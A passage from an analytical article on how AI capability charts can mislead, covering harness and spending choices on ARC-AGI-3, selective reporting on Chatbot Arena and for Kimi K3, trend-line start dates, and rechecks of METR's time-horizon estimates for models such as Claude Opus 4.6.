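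François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, accepted OpenAI's two settings because they are available to all customers and OpenAI did not develop them for this benchmark. The Decoder quotes him acknowledging "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings. He considered this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses.

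The Decoder concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was ahead of Claude Opus 5 by comparing scores from different sets of games. GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% came from the public games, while Opus 5's 30.2% came from the leaderboard, which uses hidden games. The hidden games are probably harder, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness but only 7.8% on the leaderboard. If the two settings multiplied its score by the same factor on both sets of games, it would have scored about 22% on the hidden ones, behind Opus 5. Opus 5 also ran at only one effort level, which ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) attributes to a short testing window.

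A larger mistake spread when GPT-6 Astra came out. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how many people compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the first score used the adapter and the second did not. The gap between those scores is 92 points, but it falls to 55 when both models use the Standard harness. The other 37 points come from giving GPT-6 Astra the adapter and choosing its best effort level. GPT-5.6 Sol gained only 25 points from similar settings on the public games, so the newer model may also have made better use of them. In that case, there is no single correct way to divide the 92 points between the model and the harness.

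Even the Standard harness has changed. After Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, ARC Prize announced in *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* a new default prompt that explicitly invites models to carry information forward. ARC Prize also planned a maximum cost per game, because the run had exceeded its $10,000 limit. The new prompt could raise later scores, and the cap could lower the scores of expensive models. A line from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5.2 may therefore partly reflect a change in test conditions, even if every point is labeled "Standard".

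### How publishers choose a configuration

For the ECI, Epoch AI takes each model's best score across settings. This keeps one badly chosen setting from making a strong model look weak, but it also favors models with results at more settings, because random error is more likely to raise their best score. Suppose a model has six equally good settings, its true score is 60%, and each result has random error with a standard deviation of three points. The best of the six results will average almost 64%, whereas a single result would average 60%. If newer models have more effort levels than older ones, taking the best score makes progress look slightly faster than it was.

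GPT-6 Astra's headline score of 99.9% probably reflects such luck. It came from the high setting, while the two settings above it scored 98.6% and 98.4%, and all six averaged 98.3%. The difference is small because the scores were close to 100%. It could be larger on a benchmark of a few dozen problems.

Epoch AI controls conditions more tightly when it runs a benchmark itself. For FrontierMath, it tested all models in its standard harness at maximum reasoning effort, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. This removes differences in harness, but each developer defines "maximum" for its own model, so two models at that setting may use very different amounts of compute.

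METR instead uses a development set to choose a harness for each model. The options include general-purpose designs and the companies' own coding tools, Claude Code and Codex. METR also fixes failures unrelated to ability. The final test uses separate tasks, so METR cannot tune the harness to them. It then checks whether the model had enough tokens, since a model that ran out might have succeeded with more.

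METR's description of its current process indicates that it does not use a fixed harness, although *Understanding AI Benchmarks* criticises it for doing so. The criticism would apply to a test that used the same software for every model. METR's approach has a different problem, because a comparison between two companies' models may partly reflect the quality of the companies' coding tools. An improvement in harnesses would also appear on the chart as an improvement in models.

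### Spending growth and model progress

A trend line can rise because models improve or because testers spend more on each task. Suppose that every doubling of spending adds *g* points to a score. The gap between an old model and a new one is then

$$\text{gap on the chart} = \text{gap at equal spending} + g \times \log_2\frac{\text{new spending}}{\text{old spending}}$$

Take two invented models, released a year apart, with scores on an index that has no maximum.

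| Spending per task | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| $1 | 50 | 68 |
| $4 | 56 | 74 |
| $16 | 62 | 80 |

Each doubling of the budget adds three points, and the new model leads by 18 points at any given budget. A chart that plots the old model at $1 and the new one at $16 shows a gap of 30 points, 12 of which come from the extra spending. The slope between the two models is therefore two-thirds steeper than it would be at equal budgets.

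Extending the line makes the mistake worse. A forecast of another 30 points a year assumes that models keep improving and that spending per task keeps rising 16-fold each year, to $256 after one more year and $4,096 after two. Spending could keep growing that fast for a while if the tasks are valuable enough, but readers can't see this assumption in a chart that leaves out costs.

In 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, scored almost the same as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the public tasks of the first ARC-AGI benchmark (21.2% and 21%). But in ARC Prize's tests, o1-preview took 4.2 minutes per task, while Claude took 0.3. ARC Prize predicted that charts would increasingly plot accuracy against the compute a model uses during the test.

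A chart of best scores can also hide progress. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Sol matched GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released only 11 weeks earlier, at about 15% of the cost per task. A chart without costs would show the two models at the same height and leave out this drop in cost.

Competitions with compute limits come closer to measuring progress at a fixed budget. The best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 24% in 2025 at $0.20 per task. Faisal puts the best 2026 entry at 91.25%. Spending on commercial models cannot explain that rise. However, the limits may have changed between the two contests, and competitors build their systems specifically for these puzzles. WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, also restricts what every model can use.

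### Best-effort and equal-budget testing

Best-effort testing suits questions such as whether any AI system can now find a serious security flaw. Someone who wants to exploit that ability will choose the best harness and may spend heavily, so a low-budget test with poor tools could give false reassurance. But "best effort" has no clear stopping point. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games nearly tripled within three weeks of its release because OpenAI changed two settings. A chart that dates the higher score to the model's release shows an ability the model had then but the official harness had not brought out.

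Equal-budget testing suits measuring how much models have improved, but an equal budget is hard to define. Models use different amounts of compute per token. Prices are also an imperfect measure of compute, because companies can cut them for commercial reasons. OpenAI priced GPT-6.2 Astra 20% below GPT-6 Astra and cut the price of repeated input by 60%, so the newer model would look cheaper even if it used the same number of tokens.

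An older model may gain nothing from a large budget because it repeats itself or loses track of the task, as the small Qwen model did. If a newer model can use the extra compute, that is real progress, and a test at a small budget would miss it. In the invented example, both models gained equally from each doubling, which made it possible to separate spending from progress. When models gain unequally, the share of the improvement due to spending depends on the budget used for the comparison.

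A score-against-cost curve lets readers answer both questions. Testers run each model at several effort levels and connect the resulting points. The highest point on the curve is the best score anyone obtained within the tested range. A vertical line at a chosen cost compares models on an equal budget, and a horizontal line at a chosen score shows how much the price of that score has fallen. Artificial Analysis also marks the *Pareto frontier*, the models for which no other model is both cheaper and at least as good. Of GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs on ARC-AGI-3, only the two adapter runs at high and max effort would be on such a frontier.

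ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* draws curves of this kind. According to its notes, the chart includes only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run. That limit would exclude all 12 of those runs, the cheapest of which cost $17,332. A cost limit is a sensible way to control a test budget, but readers who miss it could mistake the best system under $10,000 for the best system overall.

Full curves are also expensive. GPT-6 Astra's 12 runs cost about $358,000 in total, and repeating each one to measure random variation would double that. A publisher with less money can still state the harness, effort level, number of attempts and cost beside every score. Testing each model at two effort levels is enough for a rough estimate of how much extra spending helps, if the models' costs overlap.

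## Choosing which models, benchmarks and dates to show

Whoever draws a chart decides which models to plot, which benchmarks to count and where the trend line begins. Different selections from the same data can support different conclusions, even when every number is correct and every model ran under the same conditions.

### Which models appear

METR tells readers not to treat its time-horizon chart as "a complete record of the most capable models". METR has limited capacity and tends to prioritize models whose results will feed into an assessment of risks from autonomous AI. In May 2026 it named Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models without an estimate. Each measurement also takes at least a week or two, so the newest part of the chart is always incomplete. A few months without a new record may mean that progress slowed, or only that METR had not yet measured the best model.

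METR limits the harm from missing models by publishing every estimate it considers reliable once the model is public. The gaps therefore depend mostly on which models METR had time to test, and they bias the trend only if the untested models tend to fall on one side of the trend line.

Some charts show only record-setters, the models that beat every earlier one. This suits a reader who wants to know how the best available model has improved. But a line of records can never fall, and a model is more likely to set a record when measurement error favours it. Testing more models also tends to raise the top score. If testers measured three models one year and ten the next, all equally able, the top score would on average be higher in the second year by about 0.7 standard deviations of the measurement error.

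In a rough check using METR's figures, leaving out models that didn't set a record barely changed the trend. When METR compared its two task suites, it listed horizons on the older suite for ten models released in 2025, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet (56 minutes) to Claude Opus 4.5 (289 minutes). All but Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 set a record. An exponential trend fitted to all ten models gives a doubling time of about 150 days. A trend fitted to the seven record-setters gives about 147 days and runs about 6% higher. The choice would matter more on a chart that also included the weaker open models METR has measured.

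The choice of models mattered more for the chart of Anthropic's models in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) gives the chart's main result in its title. When dprkay redrew the chart, the trend through Mythos, Anthropic's largest model family, rose by 27–29 points a year, while a trend that left Mythos out rose by 34.8. Removing the strongest models made progress look faster, perhaps because the smaller ones were catching up by learning from Mythos.

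Starting the faster trend ten weeks later also raised dprkay's estimate of the acceleration from 1.63-fold to 1.69-fold. Both figures fall within METR's broader estimate, relayed by Mowshowitz, that capabilities are advancing faster by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 3. The claim that progress sped up holds under these changes, but the data don't support a figure as precise as "1.9-fold".

### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

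Selection can also happen before the public sees any score. On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, visitors enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model turns the votes into a score for each model. On the usual scale, the chance that model A beats model B is

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(s_A-s_B)/400}}$$

where *s* is a model's score. A lead of 17 points means winning about 52% of votes, and a lead of 100 points means winning about 64%.

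Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, audited 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several private variants of a model at once and did not have to publish every score. They counted 27 such variants from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, ten from Google between January and March 2025, and none from academic laboratories.

Publishing only the best private score favours lucky results, as does taking a model's best score across settings. If all the variants are equally good and each score has independent random error with standard deviation *σ*, the best score will on average exceed the true one by about 0.6*σ* with two variants, 1.5*σ* with ten and 2*σ* with 27. A company that tested 27 variants of its new model and one of its old model would show some progress from luck alone.

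To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model under different names. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. The researchers then submitted two different versions of a larger model. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine other models ranked between them.

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed several of the findings. It pointed out that the identical copies' confidence intervals overlap, and a 17-point gap is indeed ordinary noise when each score is uncertain by about 20 points either way. A company that publishes only its best result exploits that same noise, and the disagreement is about how much it can gain by doing so.

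| Source of the estimate | Private variants | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, as their summary gives it | 10 | About 100 points |
| The same simulation, as their main text gives it | 20 | About 50 points |
| LMArena's analysis, after 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 points |

The two figures from the simulation cannot both be right, because testing more variants should never reduce the gain. LMArena also objects that the simulation's result depends on how much the variants differ, a number that Singh and colleagues chose. That criticism is fair, so readers should not quote "100 points" as a measured effect.

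LMArena's own estimate covers only the gain from luck, which fades as new votes arrive after a model's release. LMArena says that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping companies find their best model is good. But Singh and colleagues explain that the variants of a model often excel at different tasks, and a company can pick the one that Arena voters like most. More votes will not remove that advantage. Singh and colleagues also found no guarantee that the version on the leaderboard is the one customers get.

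Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, complained that LMArena's first reply did not address the selection of the best private score. In its longer response, LMArena promised that if more than ten models were being tested privately at the same time, it would label scores "provisional" until the released model had 2,000 new votes. The label warns readers that a score may be partly luck. Singh and colleagues want the Arena to publish every private score and to cap the number of variants, for example at three per company. Publishing every score would help chart readers more, because they could see how many tries produced each point.

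Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of Singh's colleagues work at Cohere, which submits models to the Arena, and LMArena was defending its own leaderboard. LMArena says that every company may test as many variants as its capacity allows, and that in 2025 it helped Cohere test nine.

### Which benchmarks count

The Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model that anyone can download, on 16 July 2026 and published its results on 35 benchmarks. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) counts how often Kimi K3 beat three American models.

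| Rival | Benchmarks on which Kimi K3 led | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30 of 35 | 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 of 35 | 54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 of 35 | 34% |

An advertiser could use the first row to argue that Kimi K3 had overtaken American models, and a sceptic could use the last row to argue that it had not. The result against GPT-5.6 Sol is close to a tie. If two equally good models competed on 35 independent benchmarks, each would have about a 37% chance of leading on 19 or more. Counting wins also ignores their size, so a lead of 0.1 points counts as much as a lead of 20.

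Moonshot's model lost to Fable 5 on most of the benchmarks Moonshot listed, so the company did not simply hide bad results. But the list covers some abilities more than others. It has 12 benchmarks for vision, 12 for agentic tasks, eight for coding and three for reasoning and knowledge. It has none for long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and almost none for advanced mathematics. If every benchmark counts equally, vision has four times the weight of reasoning and knowledge.

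Kimi K3's rank also varied across outside tests. It came first on WebDev Arena, where models build web pages, and third on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On FrontierMath it was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, then seven months old. The article also calculates a preliminary ECI score of 155.5 for Kimi K3, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. Fable 5 scored 160.

The article then converts these results into months. A backward-looking gap is the time since the best American models were as good as Kimi K3 is now. A forward-looking gap is the time Chinese models will need to match the best American model.

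| Measure | Method | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index, backward | Nearest American models | 1.2–1.6 months |
| Intelligence Index, backward | Fitted trend lines | 2.9 months |
| ECI, backward | Nearest American models | 4.4–5.3 months |
| ECI, backward | Fitted trend lines | 6.1 months |
| ECI, forward | Chinese trend extended to Claude Mythos Preview | 11 months |

A writer could cite the same article for a headline of "six weeks behind" or "eleven months behind." The two indexes also give different forecasts. If the trends continue, Chinese models will pass American ones on the Intelligence Index in late 2027 but never on the ECI.

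The article prefers the ECI because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty and relies less on hand-picked weights, whereas agentic tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index. This is a good general reason, but somebody still has to choose which scores go into the ECI. Three of the nine sets of scores used for Kimi K3 were for mathematics, and none was devoted to vision. That selection probably hurt Kimi K3, just as Moonshot's probably helped it. The article's narrower conclusion is safer. It says that Kimi K3 was comparable to the leading American models at coding, but that its results did not show it was better overall than Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

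### Where the trend line begins

METR's Time Horizon 1.1 data give a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days for models released since 2023. Kinniment and colleagues updated the trend in November 2026. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months (110 days), and that the best models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week.

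The table extends each trend for two years from a horizon of one work week. The last column shows how long the horizon takes to reach a work year of 50 weeks.

| Trend | Doubling time | Growth in two years | Horizon after two years | Wait for a one-year horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 13-fold | 13 weeks | 36 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 48-fold | 48 weeks | 24 months |
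| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | About 100-fold | About 100 weeks | 20 months |

The horizon forecasts differ almost eightfold, and the dates differ by 16 months. A chart that shows only one of these lines hides most of this uncertainty, even if it includes a confidence interval. METR's 95% interval for the doubling time of the long trend is 162 to 223 days, which gives 10-fold to 23-fold growth in two years. For the trend since 2023, the interval is 107 to 161 days, which gives 23-fold to 113-fold growth, a range that barely meets the first.

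The November figure falls within the interval for the trend since 2023, so it is not strong evidence of a further acceleration. METR also added new tasks in that update, and this alone can change the slope.

Both long and short windows have weaknesses. The first four years of the 2019–2025 trend are based on only three models, GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. These points are far from the others, so they strongly affect the slope.

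A trend measured over a short window depends too heavily on the latest few models. In February 2026, the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal* estimated that the time horizon had doubled every 45.5 days over the previous six months. At that rate, a horizon of one work week would grow about 67,000-fold in two years, to more than 1,300 work years. The estimate came just after the release of Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was highly uncertain.

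Doubling-time estimates for short periods also change quickly. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. Five months later, METR's older suite gave 109 days for the period since 2024, because strong models released in between, such as Claude Opus 4.5, had made the line steeper.

The longest window can mislead a forecaster just as badly, though people sometimes treat it as the cautious choice. In January 2026, Cotra forecast 24 hours based mainly on the long trend, which implied a rise from about five hours to somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. The trend since 2023 would have given about 42 hours, slightly above Cotra's 80th percentile of 40 hours.

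### When selection becomes cherry-picking

Choosing a recent window is not cherry-picking if AI developers changed their methods, because older models are weaker evidence of the current rate of progress. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* identifies one such change, the arrival of reasoning models in the third quarter of 2024, and a possible second one with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

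If reasoning models are the reason for fitting only recent data, the trend line should start when those models appeared, not in 2023. METR's trend since 2024 is a closer match. Its doubling time of 89 days implies growth of almost 300-fold in two years. A statistical test is still needed to tell whether the data show a break at that date. A real break would mean the old rate is out of date, but the new rate might not last either.

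A chart is easier to trust if its author set the rule for what to include before seeing the results. METR had a practical reason for starting its comparison in 2023, because it had not remeasured any older models on the new suite. It also published the trends since 2019 and since 2024, so readers could see how the start date affected the result. Readers can also check whether a company reported the same benchmarks for its previous model. Companies sometimes have good reasons to replace a benchmark, such as saturation, but a new list that drops several of the model's weak areas is suspicious.

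A charge of cherry-picking is also easier to test when the omitted cases are available. METR's horizon data are public, so a critic who thinks it chose a convenient window can fit a different one. Only the companies and the Arena can run that kind of check on the private variants. Other readers therefore can't show that the selection changed the result, but the publisher can't expect them to assume it didn't.

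The most useful check is to repeat the calculation with other reasonable choices. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) is a good case for this check. It asks whether AI systems that improve AI research could keep accelerating progress with fixed computing hardware and human labour. In its model, this requires two ratios to exceed 1, one for the range of research tasks that AI can do and one for how efficiently it does them. The first ratio depends on the growth of METR's time horizon.

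Tadepalli reports both the 196-day and the 131-day figure and uses the faster one, arguing that it better covers the period in which people have applied frontier AI to research. With that figure, the first ratio is 3.45. With 196 days it would be about 2.3, still well above 1. The second ratio, 1.07, does not depend on the horizon, so the paper's central estimate leads to the same conclusion with either window.

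The paper's simulation varies the doubling time only between 107 and 161 days, METR's interval for the trend since 2023. Within that range, uncertainty about horizon growth has almost no effect on the outcome. But the range excludes the longer trend's 196-day doubling time, so the simulation leaves out uncertainty about which window to use. Including the longer trend would lower the share of simulations in which the acceleration sustains itself below the paper's 49%.

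## Rechecking the points on METR's time-horizon chart

The line through METR's points depends on the starting date, and each point is itself an estimate based on a small set of tasks, human times for those tasks and a fitted curve. Rechecks by METR and outsiders have changed some models' horizons by a third or more, but most rechecks have changed the doubling time much less.

### The shortage of long tasks

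The tasks in METR's 1.1 suite range in length from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. METR's sensitivity analysis of March 2026 lists 66 very short software tasks called SWAA, 157 tasks from a collection called HCAST, and five machine-learning research tasks called RE-Bench. These 228 tasks fall into about 80 families of similar tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than 228 unrelated tasks would.

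An outside critic raised the problem in late 2025, when the suite still had about 170 tasks. Only 14 of them were one to four hours long, roughly the range of horizons for that year's leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed about 60% of the tasks of one to two hours, yet METR's curve put its 50% horizon at 59 minutes. The model failed every task of two to four hours, but there were only six, mostly cybersecurity contests. The critic also noted that the task topics were public, so a developer could train a model on similar tasks, even by accident.

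A rough calculation shows that 14 tasks alone are too few to estimate a model's 50% horizon precisely. If a model has a 50% chance of completing each one, its observed success rate will typically be off by about 13 percentage points. With a *β* of 0.86, the typical slope in METR's original data, an error of that size moves the 50% horizon by a factor of 1.9. The shorter and longer tasks in the fit reduce this error.

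In January, METR (2026) enlarged the suite, raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, and revised the human completion times for 26 existing tasks. Cotra later counted 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had already solved all but five of them at least once.

The longest tasks also have the least reliable human times. Fithian reports that an expert's estimate replaces measured times for 29% of all tasks in the suite and 84% of those lasting eight hours or more. METR's November 2026 update adds even longer tasks, which give the curve more data at the long end but probably make the chart more dependent on estimates, because paying several people to attempt a task that lasts weeks is very expensive.

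### Witkin's objections to the human baselines

In January 2026, the writer Nathan Witkin published a harsher criticism, *Against the METR graph*. He argued that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace knowledge workers, and that it "cannot be saved". He objected that the tasks were unrealistic, and noted that no model had passed more than 30% of the messier half of them. But he considered the human baselines a much bigger problem.

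METR recruited its human testers mainly through its employees' professional networks. For HCAST, 140 people made 563 attempts at tasks. The original chart used 286 successful attempts on 97 of these tasks, about three per task. Witkin called it "unscientific in the extreme" to generalise from three people in one social network to software engineers, let alone to humans.

Witkin also objected to the pay. METR offered $50–100 an hour plus bonuses. Anyone who completed a task earned a bonus of half the hourly rate times the average time people spent on it, and the fastest person earned a further bonus of the full rate times that average. He argued that hourly pay rewards slow work and that most people could not count on the speed bonus.

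Hourly pay gives contractors less incentive to work slowly than it seems to. On a task that averages four hours, at $75 an hour, working an extra hour earns another $75. The speed bonus for that task is $300, and each of the three people working on it has about a one-in-three chance of winning it. A contractor who could move straight on to another task would also earn $75 for the hour there. Slow work therefore pays best for contractors who have no other task to start or no chance of being fastest. The scheme may have lengthened some completion times, but Witkin had no measurement of how much.

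His evidence on expertise is stronger, and it comes from METR's own paper. METR staff watched recordings of 50 attempts. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. METR also gave contractors some issues from its own codebase, and the engineers who maintained that code resolved the same issues 5 to 18 times faster than the contractors did. A task that METR lists at five hours might therefore take only one hour for an engineer who knows the code.

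If every horizon were too long by that much, forecast dates would be 304 to 546 days too early at a doubling time of 131 days. Whether this counts as an error depends on whose time the chart should represent. METR advises reading a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could finish in two hours. Like them, the models lack an experienced engineer's background, so the comparison is fair in this sense. But an employer deciding whether to replace an experienced engineer needs to know how long that engineer would take, and for that purpose the published horizons are too long.

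Witkin's remaining concern was that models had memorised answers. He matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the original suite to a list of contamination risks. Eleven families had public solutions, and ten more had public tasks but no public solutions. Memorised answers would raise scores on only some tasks, so their effect on a time horizon is hard to predict.

Witkin argued that such problems could distort the chart's rate of progress, although many readers had told him they would only rescale the vertical axis. He said the human times are not all wrong by the same factor. Very short tasks take almost anyone a similar time, but specialists might finish long tasks much faster than METR's contractors did. If so, METR overstates the human times most for long tasks, and true progress is slower than the chart indicates. He added that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as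 exact, and predicted that intervals for the human times themselves would be "enormous".

METR did not comment before publication. In the comments on Transformer, the AI publication that ran the article, a reader argued that the graph must contain some information and asked Witkin for testable predictions, such as how much faster people would work under different incentives. Witkin said he would consider it, but maintained that "the proper update is zero" except for someone who still doubted that AI was improving at software engineering. The reader also cited METR's finding of similar exponential trends in other fields. Witkin answered that many of the human times in that study were guesses too, and that AI companies also train their models for those benchmarks, so the trends could share these errors.

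### METR's list of limitations

On 22 January 2026, one of the time-horizon paper's main authors published a list of limitations for METR. The author concedes several of Witkin's points about the level of the horizons, including that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster than the contractors, and that other reasonable conventions for human times could change the horizons by more than a factor of 1.25. For example, METR uses the geometric mean of successful times, and the arithmetic mean would be about 25% higher because a few slow attempts pull it up. The author also writes that the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR put at 4 hours 49 minutes, could as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

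METR's defence is that the slope matters more than any single point. The paper mainly aimed to estimate the long-run trend and extend it to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, which METR expected in 2030. When METR tested the effect of random errors in the human times, the trend changed little. METR argues that errors that grow with task length would not change it much either, because the longest tasks are roughly 10,000 times as long as the shortest.

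The strength of this argument depends on how much of that range a trend covers. Suppose that a trend shows horizons growing by a factor *G*, with a doubling time of *D*, and that the overstatement of human times grows by a factor *e* over the same range. The true growth is then *G*/*e*, and

$$\text{true doubling time} = D\times\frac{\log G}{\log G-\log e}$$

*G* is about 10,000 for the long trend and about 180 for the trend since 2023, which is the ratio of Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon to GPT-4's 4-minute horizon.

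| Overstatement at the long end, relative to the short end | True doubling time, long trend | True doubling time, trend since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 196 days | 131 days |
| 2 times as large | 212 days | 151 days |
| 4 times as large | 231 days | 179 days |
| 10 times as large | 261 days | 235 days |

METR's defence is therefore stronger for the long trend than for the recent one. If contractors' times are accurate for 4-minute tasks but four times too long for 12-hour tasks, the recent doubling time is 179 days instead of 131, and much of the apparent acceleration disappears. METR acknowledges this risk in its list, crediting Tom Cunningham, a colleague, with pointing out that most of the longer tasks have no measured human times, so a consistent error in their estimated lengths could make METR misjudge how much progress sped up in 2025.

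### How failures on easy tasks raise the horizon

METR's sensitivity analysis of March 2026 concentrated on Claude Opus 4.6, whose 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes after the regularization fix.

METR took Opus 4.6's real results and changed every failure on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into a success. The resulting hypothetical model is at least as good as Opus 4.6 on every task, yet its estimated 50% horizon is 9 hours, compared with 12 hours for Opus 4.6.

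METR's fit penalizes each failure by the negative logarithm of the failure chance that the curve predicted. The penalty is 0.7 when the curve predicted a 50% chance of success, but 6.9 when it predicted 99.9%. The curve approaches 100% quickly as tasks get shorter, but models occasionally fail trivial tasks. A few such failures can add as much to the total penalty as dozens of failures on hard tasks.

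A flatter curve predicts more failures on easy tasks, which reduces this penalty. For a strong model, it also raises the 50% horizon, as the regularization mistake did. The suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it contains little evidence that could lower the curve at longer task lengths.

METR's 50% and 80% horizons are enough to reconstruct both curves approximately.

| Human length of task | Predicted success, real results | Predicted success, all tasks under 15 minutes passed |
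|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 15 minutes | 91% | 97% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 89% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 68% |
| 8 hours | 56% | 53% |
| 16 hours | 46% | 37% |
| 30 hours | 37% | 24% |

The two curves nearly agree between four and eight hours, but both are so flat there that they cross the 50% line three hours apart. The 50% horizon fell, while the 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours. Of the models METR tested, only Opus 4.6 had a substantially lower 50% horizon after this change, probably because it was closest to the limit of the task suite.

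METR then tried 11 other ways to fit the success rates. One of them caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that even the easiest task has at least a 0.5% predicted chance of failure. Another gives every model the same slope. For Opus 4.6, the reasonable methods differed by a factor of about 1.5 in the 50% horizon and 2 in the 80% horizon.

To compare the methods, METR left out one family of tasks at a time, refitted the curve and predicted the results on the missing family. The shared slope gave the best predictions on both of METR's error measures. Fithian later confirmed that the shared slope beat METR's standard method on 11 of 12 measures. With a shared slope, METR's figures imply a horizon of about 8 hours 20 minutes for Opus 4.6, which is better supported than the published 12 hours.

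### Public tasks and noisy task lengths

METR also tested whether public tasks inflate the results. Descriptions and solutions are public for 34 of the 228 tasks, or 15%. When METR removed these tasks, most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5–10%, some up and some down. This is good evidence against Witkin's suspicion that memorised solutions had raised scores generally. It does not rule out a smaller effect, because Witkin also counted tasks as risky when only the problem was public, and METR's private set may include some of those.

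Opus 4.6 was the exception, as its horizon fell by 40% to 7 hours 11 minutes. METR traced almost all of the difference to RE-Bench, whose five tasks are all public.

| RE-Bench task | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Training a chat model with reinforcement learning | 0% | 100% |
| Code contests in the Rust language | 25% | 100% |
| Small scaling-law experiment | 25% | 86% |
| Repairing a model's embeddings | 50% | 100% |

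Memorisation would produce a jump concentrated in public tasks. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained Opus 4.6 on any of the suite's public tasks, and METR ran its own simple checks and found no sign that the model had memorised the ones behind the jump. RE-Bench tasks require the model to optimise something, and it is also unusually good at other tasks of that kind. METR concluded that the scores were probably genuine, in which case the lower figure is not a correction. It does show that a handful of tasks can add almost five hours to a horizon.

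Task lengths are another source of error because people's times vary widely. If that variation is random, the average of three attempts falls within a factor of 1.8 of the true length 80% of the time. For random differences between people, having only three people per task is therefore less of a problem than Witkin suggested, but averaging doesn't remove a bias that all three share.

Random errors in METR's estimates of task length can still bias the horizons of the best models. The tasks with the longest estimates are disproportionately ones whose lengths METR overestimated, so a model that solves many of them gets a horizon that is too long.

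METR tried two ways to measure this bias. The simpler one was to count every task longer than eight hours as eight hours. The 50% horizons of recent models fell by 10–15%, and some stayed above eight hours. METR took this as a sign that gross overestimates of the longest tasks were not the main cause of the results. But it also pointed out that the cap would not correct a two-hour task it had listed at six hours.

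The second method, SIMEX (simulate and extrapolate), adds more random errors to the task lengths. METR created 200 altered datasets at each noise level, refitted the horizons, and measured how they rose as the noise increased. It then extrapolated back to estimate the horizon with no noise. This gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% lower than the uncorrected estimate. The method is very imprecise, since doubling the existing noise sometimes left the horizon unchanged and sometimes more than doubled it. METR could not rule out any correction from 0% to 60%. For models before Opus 4.5, the noise made little difference to 50% horizons.

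The next table lists METR's estimates for Opus 4.6. The last column converts each reduction into days of progress, assuming the time horizon doubles every 131 days.

| Method | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 | Equivalent progress |
|---|---|---|
| METR's standard fit | 11 h 59 min | – |
| Task lengths capped at 8 hours | About 10 h 10 min to 10 h 50 min | 20–31 days |
| Same slope for all models | About 8 h 20 min | 68 days |
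| Corrected for noise in task lengths | 7 h 38 min | 85 days |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | 97 days |
| Private tasks only, corrected for noise | 5 h 20 min | 153 days |

The reductions don't add up when the changes are combined. The noise correction lowers the shared-slope estimate by only 6%, to 7 hours 51 minutes, probably because both changes address the same flat curve. METR wrote that reasonable choices generally keep the estimate inside its confidence interval, which starts at 5.3 hours. This is true of each change in the table when made alone, but two of METR's combinations of private tasks, noise correction and another curve give estimates slightly below the interval, at 5 hours 9 minutes and 5 hours 13 minutes.

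### ErnestScribbler's reanalysis

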